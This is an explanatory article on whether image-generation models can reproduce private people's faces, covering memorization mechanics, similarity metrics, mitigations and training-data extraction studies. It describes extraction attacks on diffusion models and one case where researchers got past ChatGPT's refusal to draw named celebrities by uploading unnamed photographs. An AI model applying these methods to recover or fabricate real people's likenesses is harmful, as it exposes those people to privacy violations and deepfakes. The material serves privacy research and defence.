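# Should image models be able to render recognizable likenesses of private individuals?

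## What counts as rendering a private person's likeness?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Google's Imagen and the image generator in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned pictures, many of them gathered from the public web. Because a great many of those pictures show people, some models can draw particular real people. Film stars and presidents are the familiar cases, but private individuals raise a harder question. These are people who are not widely known and have not sought public attention, such as a schoolteacher, a neighbour or someone's former husband.

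An image model renders a private person's likeness when it produces a face that people who know the person, or a face recognition system, would take to be that person's. This definition depends only on the finished picture. A model can produce that picture in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

### From a web page to a model

Much of what outsiders know about training data comes from one public collection, LAION-5B. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built it from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that publishes a snapshot of some 3 billion web pages about once a month. They searched the pages' code for images with alt-text, a short description that a site's author adds to a picture so that, for instance, screen-reading software can read it to a blind visitor. They downloaded the images, used an OpenAI model called CLIP to score how well each text matched its picture,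 and discarded the poor matches. This left 5.85 billion image and caption pairs from about 50 billion images.

LAION-5B is a table of web addresses and captions, so anyone training a model on it has to download each image from the site that hosts it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a successor dataset built the same way, traces personal information from a website to a web archive, a table of addresses, a downloaded dataset and finally a trained model. A photographer may own a picture, and the photographer's company may have put it online, without the subject ever hearing of the page or the dataset. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a LAION author replied that this was the hosting website's responsibility. LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual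 abuse material in it, and released a version without the detected links in August 2024. By then, developers had trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen on parts of it. Commercial developers now disclose less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists only broad sources (the public internet, business partners, users and paid trainers) and mentions filtering to reduce personal information.

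Most of the models that researchers have studied closely are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe the training in a few steps. Take a training picture $x$ and mix it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $a_t$ ranges from 1, which leaves the picture clean, to 0, which leaves only noise. The network takes the noisy picture and its caption and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the error, then repeats the process with other pictures and amounts of noise.

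To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and runs the network over it many times, removing a little noise at each pass. The prompt steers every pass. A separate language model converts the words into numbers. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Responsible Diffusion* that these numbers enter the network through layers that relate the text to the picture as it forms. Starting from different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

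The version of Stable Diffusion that Nasr and colleagues examined has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. That is fewer than six parameters per image, too few to store a copy of every one. The model retains mostly general patterns, such as how light falls on a cheek or what tends to appear when a caption contains the word "teacher". It also retains some people's particular faces, and for a small number of photographs, chiefly ones that recur many times in the data, it retains enough to reproduce nearly the whole picture.

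Not all image generators use diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the one added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as an autoregressive model, which builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. The distinctions that follow apply to both kinds of model.

### Three routes to a face

In *recall by name*, a user names a person and the model draws a face it learned in training. For example, a man might type the full name of a former coworker and ask for a photograph of her at a party. If the training data held enough pictures captioned with her name, the model may have learned her face and be able to draw it.

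*Unasked reproduction* occurs when an image model renders the face of a real person whom the prompt didn't mention. For example, a bakery owner asks for a smiling woman holding a loaf, to put on a leaflet, and the woman in the image has the face of a real person whose photograph was in the training data. Neither she nor the baker knows this has happened.

A pupil saves a teacher's portrait from the school website, uploads it, and asks for a picture of her in a prison cell. The model doesn't need to have been trained on pictures of the teacher, because the upload provides her face. This route, the *supplied photograph*, also covers fine-tuning, in which a user continues a model's training on a few pictures of one person.

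Anyone judging a safeguard has to ask which of these it affects. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which describes an earlier generator, reports that ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts and removed the names of public figures. That hinders recall by name, but it doesn't affect the baker's prompt, which contains no name, or the pupil, who doesn't need one.

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran into this gap while preparing an experiment for *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. ChatGPT refused to draw celebrities by name, so they uploaded a photograph of each celebrity without the name and asked for the same person in a new pose. This worked for most of the people they tried. ChatGPT still refused a few, including Tom Hanks, and the team chose others until they had 100. They then showed 115 people a mixture of the real and generated pictures, naming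 the celebrity each time. The viewers correctly judged whether a picture was real or generated 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The refusals suggest that the system recognized some famous faces even without a name. It would have no way to recognize the schoolteacher unless the operator kept a picture of her to compare against.

If a developer deleted every photograph of the teacher from the training data, the pupil's upload would still work as before. Banning uploads of photographs of people would not change the outcome for the former colleague or the woman on the leaflet.

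### Copying a photograph and learning a face

Nasr and colleagues count a training image as extracted when someone gets the model to output a nearly identical copy. They measure the difference between two pictures pixel by pixel, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum). Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, Stable Diffusion produced an almost exact copy of her Wikipedia portrait, with a difference of 0.031.

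The prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" instead produced a new picture. The man in it is unmistakably Obama, but even the closest training images were more than 0.3 away, so under the researchers' rule it does not count as memorized. They acknowledge that the rule is deliberately strict, and that new, recognizable pictures of a person could still harm that person's privacy.

The Lotz portrait is a case of *image memorization*, in which a model can produce a near copy of one photograph. Obama is a case of *identity memorization*, in which the model has learned what he looks like and can put him in scenes that no camera recorded. A copied photograph exposes whatever was in it, including the room, the clothes and the other people present, while a learned face lets a user invent what the person was doing. The number of photographs researchers extract from a model is a poor guide to how many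 people it can draw, because a model that copied no photographs could still have learned thousands of faces.

A name in the prompt does not guarantee a likeness either. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared the names of real public figures with invented near-misses, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Given a name it has not learned, a model often makes up a plausible face from what the name suggests about sex, age or ethnic background. Across repeated requests, an invented face tends to change, while a learned one stays much the same. So the man asking for his former colleague may receive a convincing picture of an invented person. That picture is not her likeness, though it could still mislead people who have never met her.

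### How alike is alike?

People can easily judge by eye whether a picture looks like Obama, but to judge thousands of faces, researchers use face embeddings. A face recognition network turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, usually several hundred, and is trained so that lists for the same person are close together. Researchers usually measure closeness with cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. If each list is scaled so that its squares sum to 1, the cosine similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

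In a simplified example with lists of only three numbers, one photograph of a woman gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and another photograph of her gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. A stranger's photograph gives (0, 0.28, 0.96), and its similarity to the first is 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.17.

Real scores are rarely so far apart. Alper and colleagues generated four pictures for each name and averaged their similarity to a real photograph. For the actor Casey Wilson, the average was above 0.37 with two models from the SDXL family, a successor to the original Stable Diffusion, and the pictures resemble her. With two models from the Flux family, it was below 0.07, and the faces are generic. Someone still has to choose the score at which a resemblance counts as a likeness, because the calculation doesn't determine it.

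The scores also match human judgment better for some groups than for others. When Alper and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the resemblance for 100 celebrities, the correlation between ratings and scores was 0.56 overall, but 0.74 for White celebrities, 0.44 for Black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities. It was also lower for women than for men. An audit that relies on embeddings alone is therefore less dependable for some groups.

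Human judges are also bad at matching photographs of people they don't know. Bindemann and Hole (2020), in *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance*, describe an experiment in which people sorted 40 everyday photographs into piles, one pile per person. The photographs showed two people, 20 of each. The 20 participants who did not know the pair made a median of 7.5 piles, and none made exactly two. Participants who knew the pair were almost perfect. The two were Dutch celebrities, as *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* (2025) notes, so they were familiar to the Dutch participants but not to the British ones.

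The definition of a likeness therefore refers to people who know the person. A moderator at an AI company would not recognize the teacher pictured in a cell, but the teacher's pupils would recognize her at once. Strangers also mistake one person for another, so some invented faces will pass for a real person by coincidence. Only a comparison with the training photographs could show whether the woman on the baker's leaflet is a reproduction or an accidental double.

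### Where private begins

Privacy in this sense is a matter of degree, and Wikipedia gives a rough scale for its public end. Alper and colleagues selected 1,269 people from the English edition and measured their fame by page views, which ranged from about 99,000 for the singer Shakira to 10 for Remo Ruffini, who heads the fashion company Moncler. Ruffini is not obscure in Milan, so, as with the Dutch celebrities, fame depends on whom one asks. Everyone on the list was also prominent enough for an encyclopedia article, so evidence about minor Wikipedia figures such as Lotz concerns people much better known than most.

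Below that level, fame stops being a good guide because people are exposed in different ways. A model for a clothing shop may appear in hundreds of pictures across dozens of sites, but the captions describe the coat. Prompting with her name is unlikely to produce her face, though "woman in a red winter coat" conceivably might. She sought paid work, which is not the same as seeking attention. A local teacher is known to several hundred families and has perhaps one captioned portrait online. If she shares a name with a celebrity, such as Michael Jordan, a prompt with her name will produce the celebrity. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that three older models needed roughly 200 to 600 training images of a face or art style before they could imitate it. There is therefore little risk that a model could produce the teacher's face from her name, but a real risk that someone will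 give the model her photograph.

Children are the clearest case of private individuals, however much they appear online, because a parent, school or sports club chose to put them there. OpenAI set separate rules for children in its March 2025 image generator, and at launch it did not let users edit uploaded photographs of them.

For adults, OpenAI declined to draw a line between public figures and private people. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at the company, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that it did not want to decide who is "important enough" for special treatment. Instead, it offered an opt-out list for anyone its models can depict. That suits a celebrity with an agent, but a private person would first have to find out that a model can draw them. Hong and colleagues raise the same objection to opt-out schemes for datasets.

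### What a model can draw and what a service allows

OpenAI's March 2025 launch also shows the difference between capability, what a model can produce without restrictions, and permission, what the company running it lets users produce. OpenAI stated in its addendum that the new generator could often depict a public figure from a text prompt alone. The company had used technical measures to prevent its earlier DALL·E models from depicting any public figure, but it chose to let the new generator depict adult public figures, within its general rules on matters such as violence and sexual content. A refusal is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, since a service that refuses every name may be running a model that can render many recognizable faces.

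Limits on permitted likenesses can also fail. OpenAI warns that the realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 would, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, so the service checks the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts written to break its rules. One category included fabricated or compromising pictures of real people, as well as religious figures and attempts to trick the system. In that category, 1.6% of the prompts to the main model produced a forbidden image that the checks did not stop.

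The written rules are narrower than a ban on likenesses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", whether the person is famous or private. This would cover a photorealistic image of the teacher in a cell but not an obvious cartoon of her, though the separate rule against harassment might apply to the cartoon.

All of this assumes that a company runs the model for the user. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion and run it at home, where such checks are absent or easy to switch off. The remaining limits are whatever the developer kept out of the training data or removed from the model before release, and users can get around both by fine-tuning the model on a few photographs of a person.

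## Why does a model memorize some photographs and not others?

A diffusion model reaches its lowest training loss when it can only copy its training pictures. Yet most training photographs can't be recovered from the model, and why that is needs explaining as much as why the Lotz portrait can be.

### The best possible denoiser

In training, the network estimates the noise, which is equivalent to estimating the clean picture, since anyone who knows the noise can subtract it. The noisy picture is $x_t = c_t\,x + s_t\,\varepsilon$, where $c_t$ and $s_t$ are the strengths of the picture and the noise ($\sqrt{a_t}$ and $\sqrt{1-a_t}$ in the formula given earlier). Other models keep $c_t$ at 1 and add more noise.

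Suppose the training set holds $N$ pictures, $x_1$ to $x_N$. A given noisy picture could have come from any of them, each with a different pattern of noise. The loss is the squared error, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the candidates, each weighted by the probability that it was the source. Because the noise is Gaussian, that probability drops quickly with distance. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, give the result for $c_t = 1$. In general form it is

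$$\hat{x}(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_t - c_t x_i\rVert^2 / 2s_t^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\lVert x_t - c_t x_j\rVert^2 / 2s_t^2\right)}$$

With a lot of noise, the weights spread over many training pictures and the estimate is blurry. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight moves to the closest training picture. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model that fitted this formula perfectly could only return its training images.

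Suppose a training set has two "pictures" that are single numbers, +1 and −1, with $c_t = 1$ and $s_t = 0.5$, and the noisy input is −0.4. The squared distance is 0.36 to −1 and 1.96 to +1. Dividing by $2s_t^2 = 0.5$ and negating gives exponents of −0.72 and −3.92, so the raw weights are about 0.487 and 0.020. Scaled to sum to 1, these become 0.961 and 0.039, and the estimate is −0.961 + 0.039, or about −0.92.

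If the training set instead contains 100 copies of +1, each copy still has a raw weight of only 0.020, but their total weight is 1.98, against 0.487 for −1. The estimate for the same input flips to about +0.6. About 25 copies would be enough to make it positive.

The next step makes the difference permanent. Suppose the sampler halves the noise and moves the number halfway towards the estimate. Without duplicates, −0.4 becomes −0.66, and the new estimate is almost exactly −1. With duplicates, −0.4 becomes +0.10 and the new estimate is above +0.999, so the same starting noise ends as a copy of a different picture.

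### What stops real models

Real networks don't fit this formula exactly. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, sort the proposed reasons into three families. The network may have too few parameters for the number of pictures, training may steer it away from the exact solution or stop before reaching it, or its architecture may favour smoother functions. They consider it largely settled that large models don't fit the formula because training ends long before copying would begin.

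The main evidence comes from *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* by Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025). They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of faces. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps for each picture in the training set. With 1,000 faces, copying would begin after about 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 faces, after about 3 million. Stopping after quality levels off but before copying begins gives good faces that are not copies.

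Training length matters for the same reason. Gu and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 thumbnails of animals and vehicles. When they made ten times the usual number of passes through the pictures, over 90% of the model's outputs were copies. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was at most a third of its distance to the second nearest.

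Larger networks start copying their training pictures sooner. In experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, doubling a network's width roughly halved both the time before copying began and the time needed to reach good quality. Gu and colleagues measured the largest training set that a model would still copy almost entirely. It grew from about 1,000 pictures to about 5,000 as they widened the network two and a half times, while adding layers first increased it and then reduced it. Using a smaller model to limit copying sacrifices quality, however, because Marion and Wu found that larger models reached better quality before copying began.

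Theory suggests a reason why memorization need not increase one picture at a time. In a simplified mathematical setting, *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares a denoiser that has learned the general pattern with one that has stored some of its training pictures. Storing only a few pictures gives a higher training loss than learning the pattern, and storing gives a lower loss only beyond a crossover point.

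These results predict very little copying from a model trained on 160 million photographs. But the experiments used sets in which every picture counted equally, unlike on the web, where some count far more than others.

### Duplicates and captions

A photograph that appears 100 times in the training data contributes 100 times to the loss, so fitting it closely reduces the total loss more than fitting a photograph that appears once. *TACO* (2026), a study of where diffusion models store copied images, describes repetition as giving an image greater effective weight. Near copies, such as a portrait that different websites have cropped or resized, should have much the same effect. Famous people are obviously at risk, but a private person's photograph can also spread, as a stock image, a meme or a picture of an accident victim that many news sites publish.

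The researchers who extracted the Lotz portrait found that duplicated images were easier to extract, though duplication did not fully explain which images the model had memorized. Captions are a second cause. For a captioned model, the weighted average runs only over the pictures that share the caption. If only one picture has that caption, its weight is 1 and the best estimate is the picture itself, however much noise there is. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) concluded that text matters about as much as duplication. In its experiments, copying was common in models with captions and often absent in models without them.

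Gu and colleagues found that labels can increase copying without describing the pictures, as long as they are distinctive. Their model made no copies when trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures without labels, but more than 65% of its output was copies when every picture had its own uninformative label. With 5,000 pictures, going from one shared label to 1,000 randomly assigned ones raised copying from about 10% to over 90%. More specific text captions also increased copying. When the team continued Stable Diffusion's training on 400 pictures, 22% of the output was copies if every caption was "a picture", and 47% if the captions named the type of object shown.

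A full name is about as distinctive as a caption can be, so the teacher's one captioned portrait has this risk factor, but it lacks repetition. In the unique-label experiment, each picture passed through the network up to 12,000 times, vastly more often than a photograph that occurs once in a training set of hundreds of millions. By contrast, if the woman's face on the baker's leaflet is copied, a plausible source is a stock photograph that hundreds of sites published under the same bland description.

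### How copying unfolds

Prompts have extra force while a model is generating a picture, because of a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, the developer leaves out some of the captions, so that the network learns to estimate noise with and without one. At each step of generation, the program makes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

$$\varepsilon_g = \varepsilon_\emptyset + g\,(\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_\emptyset)$$

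Here $\varepsilon_c$ is the estimate with the prompt, $\varepsilon_\emptyset$ is the estimate without it, and $g$ is the guidance scale, commonly about 7. A higher $g$ makes pictures follow the prompt more closely.

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains how guidance affects a memorized picture. At the first step, the input is pure noise. Without a prompt, the best estimate is the mean of the training set. With a prompt that belongs to one memorized picture, the estimate can already be that picture. Guidance then multiplies the gap between the two estimates by $g$. In the two-number example, the mean is 0. If the prompt belongs only to +1 and $g$ is 7.5, the guided estimate is 7.5, which is in the direction of the picture but far past it. This pushes the next noisy input towards +1, so the estimate without the prompt also shifts towards +1. By the last step the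 two estimates agree, so guidance has no effect and the output is the training picture.

One experiment tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 446 prompts from an existing list of suspected copies, generating 20 images for each. For 135 prompts, at least one image closely matched the training picture. With those prompts, the prompted estimate was nearer to the training picture from the first step, and its error fell sharply over the next few. For the other prompts, the error grew. Every image used a guidance scale of 7.5, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how much copying a lower scale would prevent.

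In models without prompts, copying starts later in denoising. Dodson and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and 92.2% of its samples were copies. A second model, trained on all 50,000, copied nothing. Replacing the first model with the second at medium noise levels cut copying to zero, and the reverse swap raised the second model's copying to 92.2%. Swaps at high or low noise made almost no difference. At high noise, the weights are spread over too many training pictures to single one out. At low noise, the training examples cover too little of the space around each picture for the network to learn to copy it from points outside that space.

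The two results are consistent if a model can copy a picture only after something identifies which picture to copy. A distinctive prompt identifies it at the start of generation, while in an unprompted model the emerging image identifies it partway through.

The way Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts accidentally strengthens that signal. The program splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and CLIP's text encoder turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Every prompt must be 77 tokens long, so the software fills any empty places by repeating the end-of-text marker. CLIP's developers trained that marker's embedding to summarize the whole sentence. Kim and No (2026) point out in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that the image network therefore receives dozens of near-identical summaries of a short prompt.

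Kim and No collected 458 prompts that each reliably reproduced one training picture, then erased different parts of the text input. They compared each result with the original output using SSCD, a copy-detection score that is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. Erasing the embeddings of the prompt's own words left a similarity of 0.42, while erasing the filler that pads the input to a fixed length reduced it to 0.07. All the prompts on earlier lists of those that produced copies were shorter than 40 tokens, so much of their input was filler.

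Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder uses neutral filler, copies far less than the earlier version. Kim and No attribute this to the filler, while others attribute it to the removal of duplicate images. Both changed between versions, so comparing the two releases can't show which explanation is right.

### Ordinary faces or unusual ones?

Many researchers have expected outliers to be most at risk, because once a network has learned the general pattern, the odd pictures it still gets wrong dominate the remaining loss. The ideal denoiser gives this view some support. Dodson and colleagues prove that a picture is sure to take nearly all the weight below a certain noise level, and that this level rises with the distance to its nearest neighbour. A face unlike any other should therefore stand out at a higher noise level.

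Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found the reverse in trained networks. They first trained a model on 20,000 distinct strings of symbols, built from rules of which some were much more common than others. The model reproduced strings built from common rules earlier in training. They then trained a model on 10,000 CelebA faces, using the 40 yes-or-no labels on each photograph, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", to estimate how common its combination of features was. By the end, 29.2% of the generated images were copies, and the model had copied photographs with common combinations first. Their explanation is that common features recur throughout the data, so training constantly reinforces them, and a picture made up of such features is easier to complete.

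For diffusion models, this is more direct than the evidence that models memorize outliers, which comes largely from image classifiers, language models and theory. But it concerns the order in which copies appear in small models without captions, trained well past the point where a developer would stop. Forty coarse labels also capture little of what makes a face recognizable to friends. Still, the finding undercuts the assumption that looking ordinary protects a person from being memorized. It also means that some photographs carry more risk than others even when each appears only once.

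### Interventions while sampling

An operator can reduce copying without retraining the model. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the warning sign that most methods use. When a prompt triggers a copy, the difference between the model's noise estimates with and without the prompt is unusually large.

One approach changes the prompt, for example by adding random words to weaken its tie to a particular picture. A more careful version adjusts the prompt's embeddings until the difference shrinks. Kim and No replace the filler with exclamation marks and can also erase the end marker.

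To counter memorization, the program can also leave guidance off for the early steps, or reverse it. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) gives the reversed form as $\varepsilon_\emptyset - w(\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_\emptyset)$, where $w$ sets its strength. Reversed guidance pushes the picture away from whatever the prompt would retrieve, until normal guidance takes over. According to Kim, Kim and Lee, changing the early guidance works because it removes the first exaggerated step towards the memorized picture.

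A third option is to keep the prompt unchanged and search for starting noise that makes the difference small. Other methods alter the cross-attention layers, through which the text influences the picture. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) reports that such a change cut similarity to the training pictures from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3.

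Kim and No compared several methods on their 458 prompts. Similarity is again measured against the picture that the unmodified model produced. Prompt match is CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture fits its text.

| Change | Similarity to the original output | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|
| Random words added to the prompt | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Prompt embeddings adjusted to shrink the difference | 0.51 | 0.32 |
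| Attention altered, as in the 2024 paper | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Filler replaced with exclamation marks | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Filler replaced and end marker erased | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Kim and No tested only prompts that produce copies whatever the starting noise, a hard test that explains the weak results for the first two methods. With both changes, their own fix lowered the match between images and prompts only from 0.35 to 0.34 on 1,500 ordinary prompts. But the fix depends on a quirk of one text encoder and would not help a model that already uses neutral filler.

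Other comparisons show a larger trade-off. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, spread attention more evenly across the prompt's tokens and then strengthened the words themselves. On memorized prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, similarity to the training picture fell from 0.55 to 0.21, and the prompt match, on a slightly different scale, fell from 0.303 to 0.269. A score that predicts which pictures people prefer also fell, from 0.06 to −0.26. At equal similarity, their method kept slightly more of the prompt match than the starting-noise search did (0.273 against 0.265).

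Operators can avoid much of this drawback by treating only suspicious prompts. Joo and colleagues used the warning sign as a detector, set to flag 5% of harmless prompts by mistake. The average preference score for harmless prompts then barely changed. But similarity on memorized prompts fell only to 0.35, compared with 0.21 when they treated every prompt, because the detector missed some of them.

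None of these methods is designed to stop a model from depicting a person. Joo and colleagues give the example of a prompt for the actress Emma Watson as Belle, where success means producing a new picture of the same subject. A model that had learned the former colleague's face could still draw her.

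## Whose faces have researchers extracted from image models?

Researchers have extracted two main kinds of real faces from image models. Prompts naming public figures have produced copies of their published portraits, and prompts for a T-shirt have produced shop models. None of the studies below reports extracting the face of anyone like the schoolteacher, whose portrait appears online once. Few could have done so, because most started with pictures that recur many times in the training data.

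### Portraits of public figures

Nasr and colleagues ran the largest search, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used CLIP to convert each of 160 million training pictures into 512 numbers and treated pictures with very similar numbers as near-duplicates. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures as prompts, generating 500 images for each, or 175 million in all.

The team suspected a stored photograph if at least 10 of a prompt's 500 images were nearly identical despite different starting noise, and compared the images with the training set. Ninety-four of the suspects passed the strict test, a pixel difference of at most 0.15. Checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye raised the count to 109.

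The team recovered one photograph for every 3,700 prompts under the strict test, or every 3,200 when judged by eye, using the prompts they thought most likely to work. Most of the recovered photographs had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. The count is a minimum for the whole model because the team did not try the captions of the other 159 million or so pictures.

A recognizable person was the main subject of about 60 of the extracted images (58%). The rest were mostly products, logos, posters and art. For ethical reasons, the team printed only pictures of public figures, such as politicians, musicians and actors, who had knowingly put the pictures online. Readers therefore can't tell whether the unprinted photographs showed any private individuals.

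The team also assumed that the attacker knows the captions of some training pictures, which is a mild assumption when the target is a named person. The full caption of the Lotz portrait was "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", but her name alone was enough to retrieve it. A former coworker's name is just as easy to type, though her photograph is not repeated in the training data as Lotz's was.

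Nasr and colleagues repeated the procedure on Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, using only the 1,000 most duplicated prompts. They recovered 23 images, a rate of 2.3%, and concluded that Imagen memorizes far more than Stable Diffusion. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the Stable Diffusion search covered 350 times as many prompts, including those for pictures with fewer duplicates. If all 94 images recovered from Stable Diffusion had come from the top 1,000 prompts, its rate there would have been 9.4%.

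A second comparison is fairer and matters more for private people. The team scored every training image by its average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours, measured using CLIP embeddings, then tried to extract the most unusual ones. Imagen reproduced 3 of the top 500, or 0.6%. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the top 10,000; at Imagen's rate, it would have reproduced 60. The researchers attributed the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller training set.

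Each of the three Imagen pictures appeared only once in the training data, so a large model can copy a photograph even without duplicates. The team could not show the pictures because Google has not released Imagen's training data, and the pictures may not depict people. The team also did not test a matching group of ordinary, unduplicated photographs, so the result does not show that unusual pictures are more likely to be copied than typical ones.

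### Partial copies

A test that compares whole pictures pixel by pixel misses an image that copies only a face or a sofa. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) counted a generated image as a copy if any object in it looked the same as in a training picture, ignoring small changes such as cropping. They generated one image for each of 9,000 captions chosen at random from a 12-million-picture subset of Stable Diffusion's training data, and found 170 copies, or 1.9%. That is about 60 times the rate that Nasr and colleagues found by eye, and the looser definition accounts for much of the gap. Somepalli's team expected their figure to be too low, because they looked for matches only within the subset, and the model had trained on some 2 billion pictures.

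They also tested models trained on faces from CelebA. Those trained on 300 or 3,000 of the photographs reproduced some of them completely. A model trained on all 30,000 produced faces that were very similar but not identical to training faces. Matching objects between pictures doesn't show whether a friend would take such a face for the person in the training photograph.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a way to search for stored pictures that takes less computation. A prompt tied to a stored picture gives a sharp image after a single denoising step, while an ordinary prompt gives a blur. Webster could therefore quickly screen the captions of the 2 million most duplicated pictures and examine only the most suspicious.

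Stable Diffusion 1 yielded 153 copies. Of these, 71 were near copies of the picture paired with the caption, and 37 were near copies of a picture with some other caption. The remaining 45 were what Webster calls template verbatims, in which the model copies everything except one region. For example, if a carpet shop publishes the same photograph of a room hundreds of times with a different carpet in each, the model learns to reproduce the room and vary the carpet.

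Researchers extracted only 4 exact copies but 21 templates from Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates before training. The filter leaves in two pictures of the same room with different carpets because they are not duplicates in the usual sense. It would also leave in a hundred photos of one person in different shirts.

Copies also survive when someone adapts a model. Webster found 90 exact copies in RealisticVision, a version of Stable Diffusion 1 trained further to produce more photographic images. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) found the same pattern in a later release of RealisticVision, which reproduced 30 of the pictures tested. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced 36, including 29 of those 30.

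Loose tests can also flag images that aren't copies. A caption describes its picture, so an image generated from the caption will resemble that picture even if the model never stored it. Majhi and Bagchi tested whether generated images resembled the caption's own photograph more than they resembled random photographs. This test flagged 596 of 2,365 photographs that the model had not memorized. For faces, this means that a prompt such as "bearded man in a green apron" will produce someone who looks rather like any man who fits that description.

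Majhi and Bagchi's remedy was to compare each suspected copy with the results for captions whose pictures the model had not memorized. They tested 61 pictures from a public list of copies that other researchers had verified. Of these, 36 passed when they scored each picture by its typical output and held the expected share of false alarms to 5%, or about two pictures. When they used the closest output instead, 46 passed. A pixel comparison found copies of only five. The list is mainly product photographs, with a few portraits. Majhi and Bagchi describe any such audit as a lower bound because it can only confirm candidates that somebody has already found.

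### Shop models and shopping phrases

All these searches used prompts taken from captions in the training data, so they don't show whether someone like the baker, who has never seen a training caption, could get a real face by accident. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2026) provides the evidence closest to that case.

A print-on-demand company photographs a model once in a plain shirt for its online listings. Software then lays each customer's design over the shirt, so the same body and face appear in thousands of listings, often on several websites. Each caption has a few words for the design, then a fixed product name such as "Unisex T-Shirt". The face recurs with a nearly constant phrase, and these are the two conditions that favour memorization. Software that looks for duplicate pictures often misses these because the designs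 differ.

The team did not use the training data. They asked ChatGPT to name print-on-demand shops likely to be in LAION-5B and collected 108 product phrases from archived copies of the shops' pages. They put a simple description in front of each phrase, choosing from "Galaxy", "Floral", "Abstract Art", "I Heart ML", "blue" and "red", and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Software masked the part that a design would cover, such as the front of a shirt, and grouped images whose remaining parts were almost identical. Because the masking software missed some cases, the team also looked through the images by eye. They then searched the web for the original photographs.

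Of the 108 phrases, 43 (40%) produced at least one template, for a total of 67. These included rugs, shower curtains, backpacks and phone cases, and the paper doesn't give a separate count for people. It shows three examples traced to listings on the shopping sites Redbubble and Zazzle, from the prompts "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt", "Abstract Art Graphic T-Shirt Dress" and "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt". It also reports that "blue Unisex T-Shirt" yields a real person's face. The researchers identified one of the human models by name through a 2018 magazine article.

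These people agreed to appear in shop pictures, but not in any image a stranger might generate. Yarkoni and colleagues add that an ordinary user would probably assume the person in the image was synthetic.

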